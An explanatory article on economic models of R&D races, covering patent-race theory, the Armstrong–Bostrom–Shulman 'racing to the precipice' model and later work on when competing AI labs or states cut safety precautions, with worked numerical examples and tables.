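# When R&D race models predict that firms will skimp on safety

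## Why would a firm in a race spend less on safety?

An R&D race is a competition to develop a technology in which finishing earlier, or being ahead, brings a larger reward. Two drug companies seeking the same patent are in an R&D race, and so are the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Economists began to build game-theoretic models of such races in the late 1970s to find out whether rivalry makes firms spend too much or too little on research, and they did not consider whether the technology might be dangerous.

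Later models add a technology that can do harm and safety work that makes harm less likely. Safety work can be testing, research, safeguards or waiting, all of which take time or resources that a firm could have used to move faster. The worry is that a firm in a race will skimp, meaning that it will do less safety work than some stated benchmark. Whether a firm skimps can depend on the benchmark chosen, and a firm can fall short of one benchmark even if it has no rivals.

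R&D competition is a race because of how it rewards firms. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) compare it to an athletic race, in which the first to finish wins the largest prize, perhaps the only one. If the winner holds a patent that nobody can invent around, the runner-up may earn nothing. The prize in this sense is the difference between what a firm gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses.

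### Patent races without danger

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which identical firms each decide once, at the start, how much to invest. A firm's investment sets its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that it has not done so yet, so the date of discovery remains random. The first firm to succeed collects a reward V and the others get nothing. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) puts this and the other early models into one notation, with x for a firm's hazard rate and c(x) for what that rate costs. If one firm has a rate of 0.2 a year and its only rival has a rate of 0.1, the faster firm wins with probability 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, and the discovery takes on average 1/0.3 years, or a little over three.

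A firm that raises x gets the invention sooner, which is valuable because money now is worth more than money later. It also becomes more likely to win. The earlier date benefits the firms as a group, but one firm's better chance of winning reduces its rivals' chances. With n identical firms and a discount rate r, each firm raises its rate until the marginal cost c′(x) equals (r + (n − 1)x)V/(r + nx)². Firms that acted as one would stop where c′(x) equals rV/(r + nx)². The extra term in the numerator, (n − 1)xV, comes from each firm's incentive to take the prize from its rivals.

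If V is 1, the discount rate is 5% a year, and the cost is x²/2, two racing firms each choose a rate of about 0.50, and the discovery takes a year on average. If they acted together, they would each choose about 0.22, and the discovery would take 2.3 years on average. Each firm's expected payoff would then be 0.42, compared with 0.35 when they race.

Loury concluded that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is socially optimal, and that free entry then brings in too many firms. This result assumes that the winner's reward equals the invention's whole value to society, so that what is best for the firms is best for everyone. Grossman and Shapiro attached the same condition to their version of the result. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded more cautiously that competition in R&D raises the level of innovation,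 possibly beyond the social optimum, and that research may go too fast.

The early models differ on how an additional rival affects each firm's effort because they make different assumptions about how firms pay for research. In Loury's model, each firm pays a lump sum at the start, and a third firm makes each one try less because each has a smaller chance of winning. With the numbers above, each firm's rate falls from 0.50 to 0.47, although the combined rate rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and the discovery comes earlier. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), each firm pays a running cost until one of them succeeds, and a third firm makes each one try harder. With the same numbers, each firm's rate rises from 0.68 to 0.80. A lump sum is the same size however soon a rival wins, so it becomes less worthwhile as the chance of winning falls. A running cost ends when the race does.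 More rivals also make it less valuable for a firm to stay in an undecided race, so it has more to gain from winning right away.

Vickers found it unsatisfactory that the two models give different results and are hard to choose between. He also warned against treating the results as direct opposites, since one concerns the total a firm spends and the other how fast it spends. A firm in Lee and Wilde's race may spend faster and still spend less in total, because the race is shorter. The results of models of dangerous races also depend on details that look like technicalities.

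As Vickers also remarked, these are not strictly models of races, because a firm's past effort doesn't improve its chances. A firm that has worked for ten years is no closer to the discovery than it was on its first day, so no firm is ever ahead. Racing too hard wastes the firms' money but does no other harm, and customers get the invention sooner. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) distinguishes its model from this literature by including a risk that research will cause a disaster that strikes all the firms.

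### Speed against safety

Safety work slows a firm down when it uses scarce resources that could otherwise go into speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn give a bare version of this trade-off in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first but leaves less for safety, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. In AI, the scarce resource is largely computing power. A frontier lab can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or study how to make models safer, and Gan (2026) stresses in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a chip used for one job is not available for another.

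Waiting is also a safety measure, because safety knowledge builds up over time. A firm can therefore skimp on safety without dropping any tests, by moving on before that knowledge has caught up. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage of development to about 36% of what it would have been, though this figure comes from an illustrative scenario, not from measurement.

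Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, described what a company may give up by developing AI responsibly. It has to pay to collect better data, test its systems and study their social effects, and sometimes it has to drop a lucrative product. It may also lose a first-mover advantage, since the first company in a market may secure patents or secrets, tie customers to its product and get hold of scarce talent or hardware before others do. But Askell and colleagues acknowledged that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and they offered their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases. If coming first brings little benefit, a firm has much less reason to skimp on safety.

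Suppose that coming first brings a large reward. If one company cuts its testing, its expected place in the race improves and the others fall back, which gives them a reason to cut as well. The cutting stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. This equilibrium need not be good for any of them, because once all have cut, each has roughly the same place in the race as if none had, but is building a more dangerous product. Askell and colleagues classed this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to gain by defecting.

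### Too little compared with what?

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that produced it. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as the occupants who chose it.

Suppose three firms of equal size are each about to release a similar product. If one of them tested for another month, the chance of a disaster would fall by one percentage point. A disaster would cost each firm $1 billion and everybody else a total of $20 billion. The extra month of testing is therefore worth $10 million to the firm that does it, $30 million to the three firms together, and $230 million to society as a whole. If the month costs $20 million, a firm acting alone will skip it, although the three together would want it done. If it costs $100 million, even the three together would skip it, although society would be better off with the delay.

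The joint benchmark is the level of safety work that would maximise the competitors' combined payoff. The social benchmark is the level that would be best if we also count customers and everyone exposed to the harm. In the example, a firm that considers only its own $10 million does less safety work than either benchmark.

A racing firm has two separate reasons to spend less on safety than the joint benchmark. First, it ignores the damage to its rivals. This damage is part of what Gan calls the hazard externality, the added risk from one competitor's speed that falls on others and so doesn't affect that competitor's decision. Second, while the firm tests, a rival may release first and take its customers. The firm counts this as a loss, but the three firms as a group would not, because the rival gains what the firm loses. The same incentive to finish first made the firms in Loury's model spend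 too much on R&D.

If the three firms merged, they would no longer compete for customers, and the merged firm would bear all $3 billion of the industry's losses. It would pay for the $20 million month but still refuse the $100 million one, because it would not bear the $20 billion of outside damage. So a firm with no rivals can also do too little safety work by the social benchmark, and finding that a company skimps does not show that a race caused it. Askell and colleagues made the same point about a company that is guaranteed to be first. On profit grounds alone, it will invest in safety only as far as customers, liability law and regulators reward it for doing so.

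All three of these incentives can fail. Customers cannot judge the safety of complex software. A court can make a company pay only as much as it has, so the company has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would exceed its assets. Regulators may not understand the technology well enough to set the right rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the incentive to invest in safety is weaker where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Competition adds to the pressure, according to the same report, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

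The race can also have an effect on its own, separate from that of damage to outsiders. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release a risky AI product. It finds that competition can make them release it inefficiently early, even where firms maximising joint profit would have chosen the best time for society.

The pace that firms would choose jointly can be slower than the pace that is best for society, because customers lose something for every month they wait and firms that plan together may give that loss too little weight. Gan's common rule for labs is a joint benchmark of this kind, and he separates it from the social optimum because it leaves out both customers' gains and outsiders' losses. Competition law exists largely because agreements among rivals tend to hurt their customers. A price war is also a collective action problem for the firms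 in it, but it benefits buyers. So when a model predicts less safety work than competitors would choose jointly, we need to know who bears the harm before we can call the result bad for society.

### A race to build a dangerous technology

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman represent both the race and its danger in a model simple enough to solve by hand. They had AI in mind but thought the model would fit other technology races with a large advantage to finishing first. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

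Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the technology. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.6 scores 0.1, while a rival with capability 0.5 and safety 0.3 scores 0.2. The less capable team wins because it is less careful, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

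A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse that outcome is for the team than its own success. An enmity of 1 makes a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Ordinary commercial competition can produce this value without any hatred. For example, a company that considers only its own finances has an enmity of 1 if either losing the race or a disaster would bankrupt it.

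How careful the teams are depends on what they know. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The authors argued that this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what money and staff they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

Since all the teams are in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level, s. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. Whether one team would gain by cutting its own safety by a tiny amount, ε, depends on three quantities.

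The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. For any given score by the best rival, the cut changes the outcome only if the team would otherwise have fallen short by less than ε. The team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are.

Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team. If the team wins, its technology works with probability s, and the team gets 1 if it does. If a rival wins, the rival's technology also works with probability s, and the team gets 1 − e if it does. The expected difference is s − s(1 − e), or se. Multiplying this by the added chance of winning, ε/μ, gives a gain of ε × se/μ.

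But the cut makes a disaster more likely if, and only if, the team wins. The team would have won with probability 1/n even without the cut, so the expected loss from the added danger is ε/n.

Teams go on cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and they stop where se/μ = 1/n. That gives

s = μ/(en),

with a ceiling of 1, since nobody can be more than completely safe. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

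With μ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, start from complete safety and let one team give up 0.01 of it. It gains 0.01 in expected payoff and loses 0.005, so it makes the cut, and so does its rival. At s = 0.5 the gain has shrunk to 0.005 and the cutting stops. Other values follow from the formula:

| μ (range of capability) | e (enmity) | n (teams) | s (safety) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
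| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 75% |

Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the danger from 50% to zero, but with five teams it reduces the danger only from 80% to 60%. Adding teams increases the danger here because each team is less likely to be the one whose recklessness matters. A team's expected loss from cutting safety therefore shrinks with 1/n, where n is the number of teams, while its gain does not depend on n.

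The gain is also proportional to s, so a firm has more reason to skimp on safety when its rivals are careful. If everyone is careful, the winner will probably have something that works, which makes winning valuable. There is little point in taking more risk to win when everyone is already reckless, because winning would probably end in disaster.

The hardest parameter to interpret is μ, which represents how much winning depends on skill rather than risk-taking. A team that abandons all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If capability ranges from 0 to 10, that helps only a little, and an average team that takes every risk still loses to a very good one that takes none. If capability ranges only from 0 to 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by being careless, and as μ approaches 0 the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. The inverse, 1/μ, measures the model's decisiveness,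 which is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues saw little room for policy to change μ, since the technology largely fixes it. They suggested only steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Enmity looked easier to change, for instance through joint projects or shared discoveries.

The teams do much worse in equilibrium than they would if all of them chose complete safety, though each wins with probability 1/n either way. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.25 in equilibrium, compared with 0.5 under complete safety. With five teams, the figures are 0.04 and 0.2.

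Safety's only drawback in this model is that it lets a rival get ahead, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. This simplifies the algebra, but the earlier example left open whether a merged firm would do the same. The model leaves out the expense of testing and the delay to customers, and it assumes that full safety is always achievable. The joint and social benchmarks therefore coincide at s = 1, and all of the danger comes from the race. The formula can show how a race increases the risk, but not how much risk would remain without one.

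### Assumptions that later models drop

Armstrong and colleagues named several possible refinements to their model: less precise information about capabilities, enmity that varies between pairs of teams, uncertainty about how safe a project is, and a process that unfolds over time. They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's, and the results depend a good deal on what the teams know.

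The teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh class the model as static. In their own model, two firms can change speed at any moment. In their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop for good and may see a rival stop. A team that slows down in the one-off model only loses ground, but when a rival can see a firm slow down and respond, the rival may slow down too.

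The modelled race also has exactly one winner and one finish line. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI would have a finish line and thought it might instead be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead. Companies in such a race still face pressure to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small. But falling behind does not mean losing everything, and the leader has to keep defending its position.

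Another assumption in this model is that only the winner's precautions matter. A reckless team that loses does no harm, because its technology never comes into use. Gan instead assumed that a catastrophe starting at any frontier lab destroys what all of them have at stake. In that case, the losers' carelessness adds to everyone's danger, and a careful leader cannot make itself safe through its own precautions alone.

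A firm's score is its capability minus its safety, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. Askell and colleagues pointed out that safety work may well help development, and that firms would still have a reason to skimp on it if the same money would help more elsewhere. But if customers pay more for the safer product, or a regulator keeps the unsafe one off the market, safety can raise a firm's score, and the incentive to cut it may disappear.

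## Is a close race more dangerous than one with a clear leader?

The formula μ/(en) applies to teams that don't know how they compare, so no team can cut safety because a rival is close, or relax because it is well ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which every team knows every team's capability. The danger is then greatest when the race is close. Economists had already found that patent races tend to be fiercest when the firms are level. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that under some conditions a race becomes safer when the competitor that is behind catches up.

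### How a lead pays for safety

Let Δ be the lead, meaning the leader's capability minus the runner-up's. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can beat its score only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Its technology would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The runner-up is content to stay behind as long as

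s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants s to be as high as possible, because s is the chance that its own technology will work. But if s goes above Δ/e, the runner-up will find it worthwhile to cut enough safety to overtake. So the leader chooses Δ/e, the highest level that keeps the runner-up from competing, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

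Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the runner-up and losing would be worth 0.35, so it would overtake the leader. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the runner-up has to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 and losing would be worth 0.2, so the runner-up would no longer gain by competing.

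| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The runner-up's figures come from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which also derives the same result for the leader as a special case of a more general model. The runner-up's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. At these levels the two scores are practically equal, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful. The runner-up is always less careful than the leader, but this matters only because it forces the leader to be less careful.

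With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages two thirds. The chance was one half for teams that knew nothing, which raises the question of whether competitors should know each other's positions.

All this assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck, so that a team with a slightly lower score might still win. When decisiveness (how much a higher score improves a team's chance of winning) is low, even evenly matched rivals choose a high level of safety, because cutting it would hardly improve their odds. A close race is therefore dangerous in this model only if a small advantage is likely to settle it.

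### Why laggards drop out of patent races

Vickers imagined a foot race in which running is painful, and more so at higher speeds. A runner who starts far behind may decide that trying is pointless, and the leader can then finish at a comfortable pace. The difficulty was to show that rational firms would behave this way and to determine how large a lead would make a rival give up.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with an extreme case. Firms gain experience as long as they stay in the race, which raises their chance of making the discovery. The patent is worth pursuing if only one firm is in the race, but not if two are. If one firm has any head start, even a single day, the other drops out at once, although it could still have won by luck. Economists call this preemption.

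The argument works backwards from a later point in the race. The firm that started first will be the first to have enough experience that continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. From then on, the rival would be racing at a loss against a firm that will never leave, so it would drop out. Since both firms can foresee this, the rival has no reason to start.

A laggard stays in the race only if it can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite; a chance of winning by luck is not enough. Fudenberg and colleagues described two ways this can happen. If the research has several stages, the laggard may make an early breakthrough and move ahead. If the firms see each other's efforts only after a delay, the laggard has time to catch up before the leader can respond.

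In their model of the second case, effort depends on the gap between the firms. In each period a firm can take one step, or two at more than twice the cost. If the firms are level and the finish is near, both take two steps. If one firm is two or more steps behind, it drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period.

When the leader is only one step ahead, both firms randomize how fast they go. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10, and two steps cost 30. The leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps in total wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. In equilibrium, the laggard drops out with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes two steps, while the leader takes one step with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes two. Taking two steps gives the laggard a 0.6 chance of a tie worth 50, for an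 expected payoff of 30, which equals its cost.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that otherwise competition affects it only in the first stage. Which firm wins depends on how far each has to go, how much each values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each makes progress. A firm further from the finish can therefore drive out the front-runner if it values the prize much more.

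If luck affects every stage, a laggard may keep going with less effort. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the laggard, and both make more effort as the gap narrows. Vickers had earlier worked out an example in which firms must complete three stages to win a prize worth 1. Effort is a firm's chance per unit of time of finishing its current stage. If each firm has one stage left, each chooses an effort of 0.67. If the leader has one stage left and the laggard has two, the leader chooses 0.38 and the laggard 0.25. If the laggard has three left, they choose 0.17 and 0.07.

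Laboratory evidence gives these predictions mixed support. In a patent-race experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), tied players made the most effort, leaders made less, and followers made the least. But an earlier test of the 1987 model, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that the race did not turn into something like a monopoly as the gap widened.

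None of these patent-race models includes a risk of harm, so any conclusion about safety is an inference from what they predict about speed. If hurrying leaves less time for testing, a leader whose rival has dropped out has more time to test. But the leader in these models slows down because speed is expensive, and it could keep the money it saves instead of spending it on testing. Like any other firm without a rival, it has weak reasons to protect outsiders.

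### When a laggard would rather gamble

A laggard in a patent race can speed up, slow down or drop out. Stafford and colleagues added the option of deploying a technology before understanding it well enough to use it safely. They were modeling competing states, but the same game could also describe firms.

Two players each start with a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In every period, each has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so a player that is behind may catch up. Each then chooses to wait, deploy the strongest version its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Stronger versions are more likely to win, but the risk of disaster is highest when a player deploys the strongest version it can build, and lower when it stays a level below. A player at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely.

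A player who waits risks letting the other win first. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both players get −1 if there is a disaster. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity means the same thing in both models. If an attempt fails without causing a disaster, the race continues.

When the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1, the laggard can only deploy the strongest version it can build, at the higher risk. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally strong version that it understands better. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this cuts the risk of disaster from 11% per attempt to 1%.

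A simplified example shows why some laggards won't wait. Suppose the laggard has one chance to deploy a crude version, which has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. If the laggard waits or its attempt fails harmlessly, the leader wins safely. The laggard's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −e if the leader wins safely, where e is its enmity. Waiting therefore gives it −e, while deploying gives it −0.1 − 0.5e, so it gambles if its enmity is above 0.2. If the crude version had only a 10% chance of winning and an 80% chance of failing harmlessly, the laggard would gamble only if its enmity were above 0.5.

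What matters in this calculation is enmity multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. The main result of Stafford and colleagues depends on the same product:

- If the product is high, the laggard gambles while it is behind. Once it has caught up, it can have the same chance of winning at much less risk, so the overall danger falls.
- If the product is moderate, because the players are less hostile or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits. It starts to deploy only after it has caught up, so the close race is the more dangerous one.
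- If the product is very low, both players wait until someone has mastered the technology, and there is no danger in either case.

A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful. A disaster would hurt both firms, whichever caused it, so the leader may take more risk to end the race before the laggard can try to win it.

Stafford and colleagues proved this pattern for a limited range of parameters, but their numerical calculations suggest it holds more widely. Where the game had several equilibria, they used the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so real competitors could do worse. In the experiment reported in Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), trailing players chose the unsafe option more often, which is some evidence that falling behind encourages risk-taking.

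At least one competitor in a historical race thought it was far behind and did not give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had developed 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the build-up to secrecy, which kept the United States from observing the true gap, but high enmity could also explain it. Either way, the episode is evidence that a competitor that believes it is behind may speed up, though it doesn't show how much safety the United States gave up to do so.

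### Why the models disagree

The table compares the predictions. Stafford and colleagues' basic model has only one size of gap, so for that model "medium" means the laggard's technology could still win, and "wide" means it almost certainly could not.

| Model | Narrow gap | Medium gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Most dangerous | Less dangerous | Safe once the lead equals the enmity |
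| Fudenberg and colleagues (speed only) | Both firms hurry | The laggard either sprints or drops out | The laggard drops out and the leader slows down |
| Stafford and colleagues, high enmity | Less dangerous | Most dangerous | Less dangerous, because the laggard waits |
| Stafford and colleagues, moderate enmity | Most dangerous | Less dangerous | Less dangerous |

The models disagree partly because they differ on whether a laggard's carelessness can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that it cannot, so in their model the race is safe once the leader is far enough ahead to be careful. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader is completely safe, but the runner-up has a safety level of only 0.5. That race would still be dangerous if the runner-up's technology also came into use.

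Emery-Xu and colleagues studied races in which the loser's precautions also count, so overall safety is a weighted average of the two competitors' safety levels. In Armstrong and colleagues' race between two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with μ = e = 1, each team chose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams' precautions count equally, each chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each team chooses less safety because being careful slows it down as much as before but does only half as much to make its own victory safe.

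The models also differ on whether a laggard can still win by taking risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can always keep the runner-up from deploying anything by giving up enough of its own safety. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model with delayed information, a firm that is two steps behind drops out because it cannot get ahead even by going as fast as it can. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard still has a chance to win because the leader's own attempt may fail.

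How dangerous a race is therefore depends on more than the size of the lead in months. It also depends on whether the laggard could still win with a rushed product, and on who would suffer if that product went wrong. Stafford and colleagues noted that their results depend on a player being able to win from behind. If a race instead ended when one side fell so far back that it gave up, they would expect the most corner-cutting when one side was close to giving up.

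When a capable and hostile laggard is tempted to gamble, outsiders could in principle reduce the danger by helping it catch up or by helping the leader extend its lead. Stafford and colleagues considered both options for great powers such as the United States and China but warned against treating either as a general rule. They thought reducing enmity might be more effective, since it never increases the danger in their model or in that of Armstrong and colleagues.

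## How much depends on what the winner gets?

A leader gives up safety, and a laggard gambles, only to avoid losing. How far they will go depends on how much money is in the market they compete for, how unequally the winner and loser divide it, and how decisive a small advantage is.

Suppose two evenly matched firms are about to launch rival products. The winner will get $10 billion and the loser $2 billion, so each firm's expected payoff is $6 billion. If one firm skips its final tests, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%, but there is now a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. Its expected payoff still rises to $7.1 billion, so it has an incentive to skip the tests, and so does the other firm. If both skip them, each again has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is 19% and each firm's expected payoff falls to $4.9 billion.

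The table changes one feature of this market at a time and shows what a firm can expect if its rival does the tests.

| Market | Winner and loser get | Chance of winning without tests | Payoff with tests | Payoff without tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10bn and $2bn | 73% | $6.0bn | $7.1bn |
| Twice as large | $20bn and $4bn | 73% | $12.0bn | $14.1bn |
| Divided more equally | $6.5bn and $5.5bn | 73% | $6.0bn | $5.6bn |
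| Less decisive | $10bn and $2bn | 52% | $6.0bn | $5.6bn |

A more equal division of the market or a less decisive contest makes testing worthwhile. Doubling the size of the market makes no difference. A disaster would wipe out the whole market, so the possible loss doubles along with the possible gain.

Market size does matter when the downside of going faster doesn't grow with the market. In Loury's patent race, that downside is research spending, and with the numbers used earlier, doubling the reward raises each firm's rate of discovery from 0.50 to 0.71. Similarly, if a disaster could kill the people who run the firm, a larger market would make them more willing to take the risk.

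Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, varied two of these features separately in a model of two states that can either race or pause. A mutual pause was stable under a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage was smaller, and also when there was more uncertainty about whether racing would bring victory.

### How decisive is a small advantage?

A contest success function is a rule that turns competitors' efforts into their chances of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of these rules. If two firms make efforts C₁ and C₂, the odds that the first firm wins are

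(C₁/C₂)ᵐ in the ratio form, and

exp[k(C₁ − C₂)] in the difference form.

The parameters m and k measure decisiveness. When they are zero, effort makes no difference and the contest is a lottery. When they are very large, the competitor that puts in more effort is almost certain to win. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the same about the team with the highest score.

| Efforts | Ratio, m = 1 | Ratio, m = 10 | Difference, k = 0.01 | Difference, k = 0.1 |
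|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 against 100 | 52% | 72% | 52% | 73% |
| 210 against 200 | 51% | 62% | 52% | 73% |
| 220 against 200 | 52% | 72% | 55% | 88% |

With efforts of 110 and 100, the two forms give almost the same results. When both firms make much more effort, the results differ, because an advantage of 10 units then matters less in the ratio form but matters equally at any scale in the difference form.

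The choice of form also affects whether firms race at all. If neither makes any effort, each has an even chance of winning. In the ratio form, either firm could then raise its chance from 50% to 100% with the smallest possible effort, so they cannot both stay out. In the difference form, the first unit of effort raises a firm's chance only slightly, by about one percentage point if k = 0.04. If the prize is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs 1, that gain only just covers the cost, so neither firm has a reason to start.

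One firm may also give up while the other continues. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one competitor and 100 to the other. The first makes an effort of about 66 and has a 93% chance of winning, while the second makes no effort and still has a 7% chance.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts where the weaker side has refuges and information is poor. A market where some customers stay with the weaker supplier seems closer to the difference form. Using the ratio form guarantees some racing in a model, however small the prize.

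### A race between three AI labs

Gan used the difference form to model frontier labs, with arrival dates in place of efforts. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only four months, from 18 to 22.

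Some of the danger comes from using a powerful model, and some from training a more powerful one. Safety knowledge reduces both. A slower lab has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so slowing down reduces the total risk.

A lab's expected payoff is

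(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for time) × (B + pΠ).

If there is no catastrophe, every lab has a business worth B, and the winner gets an additional prize, Π. A lab's chance of winning is p. Gan set the prize at three times B, so the winner gets four times as much as a loser, and the prize is half of the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

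Suppose one of three evenly matched labs could arrive a month earlier. Its chance of winning would rise by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is 3B, that is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of the 2B the lab can expect. Getting its money a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%.

Arriving earlier raises the risk of catastrophe. Gan measures this by the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total danger. Each lab's business becomes safer by the full value of a month if all three labs delay, but by only a third of it if one lab delays alone. A lab acting alone will therefore accept a month of delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

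Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains on the others by finishing earlier. A month of delay costs the labs only the 0.25% from waiting for their money, and they get its full benefit. They therefore keep slowing down until the benefit of another month falls to 0.25%.

The two forces that make the racing labs depart from the common rule are the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. Gan removed the contest by awarding the prize through a lottery that does not depend on arrival dates, and removed the externality by making each lab count all the danger its own research adds.

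| Forces at work | Value of a month needed to justify delay | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule almost stops capability research, but the labs still finish within six years because their computing power keeps doubling. A less drastic rule would reduce the risk much less. If it could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

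The risk is 75% under racing, 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the gap, and removing the hazard externality then closes the other 9%. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

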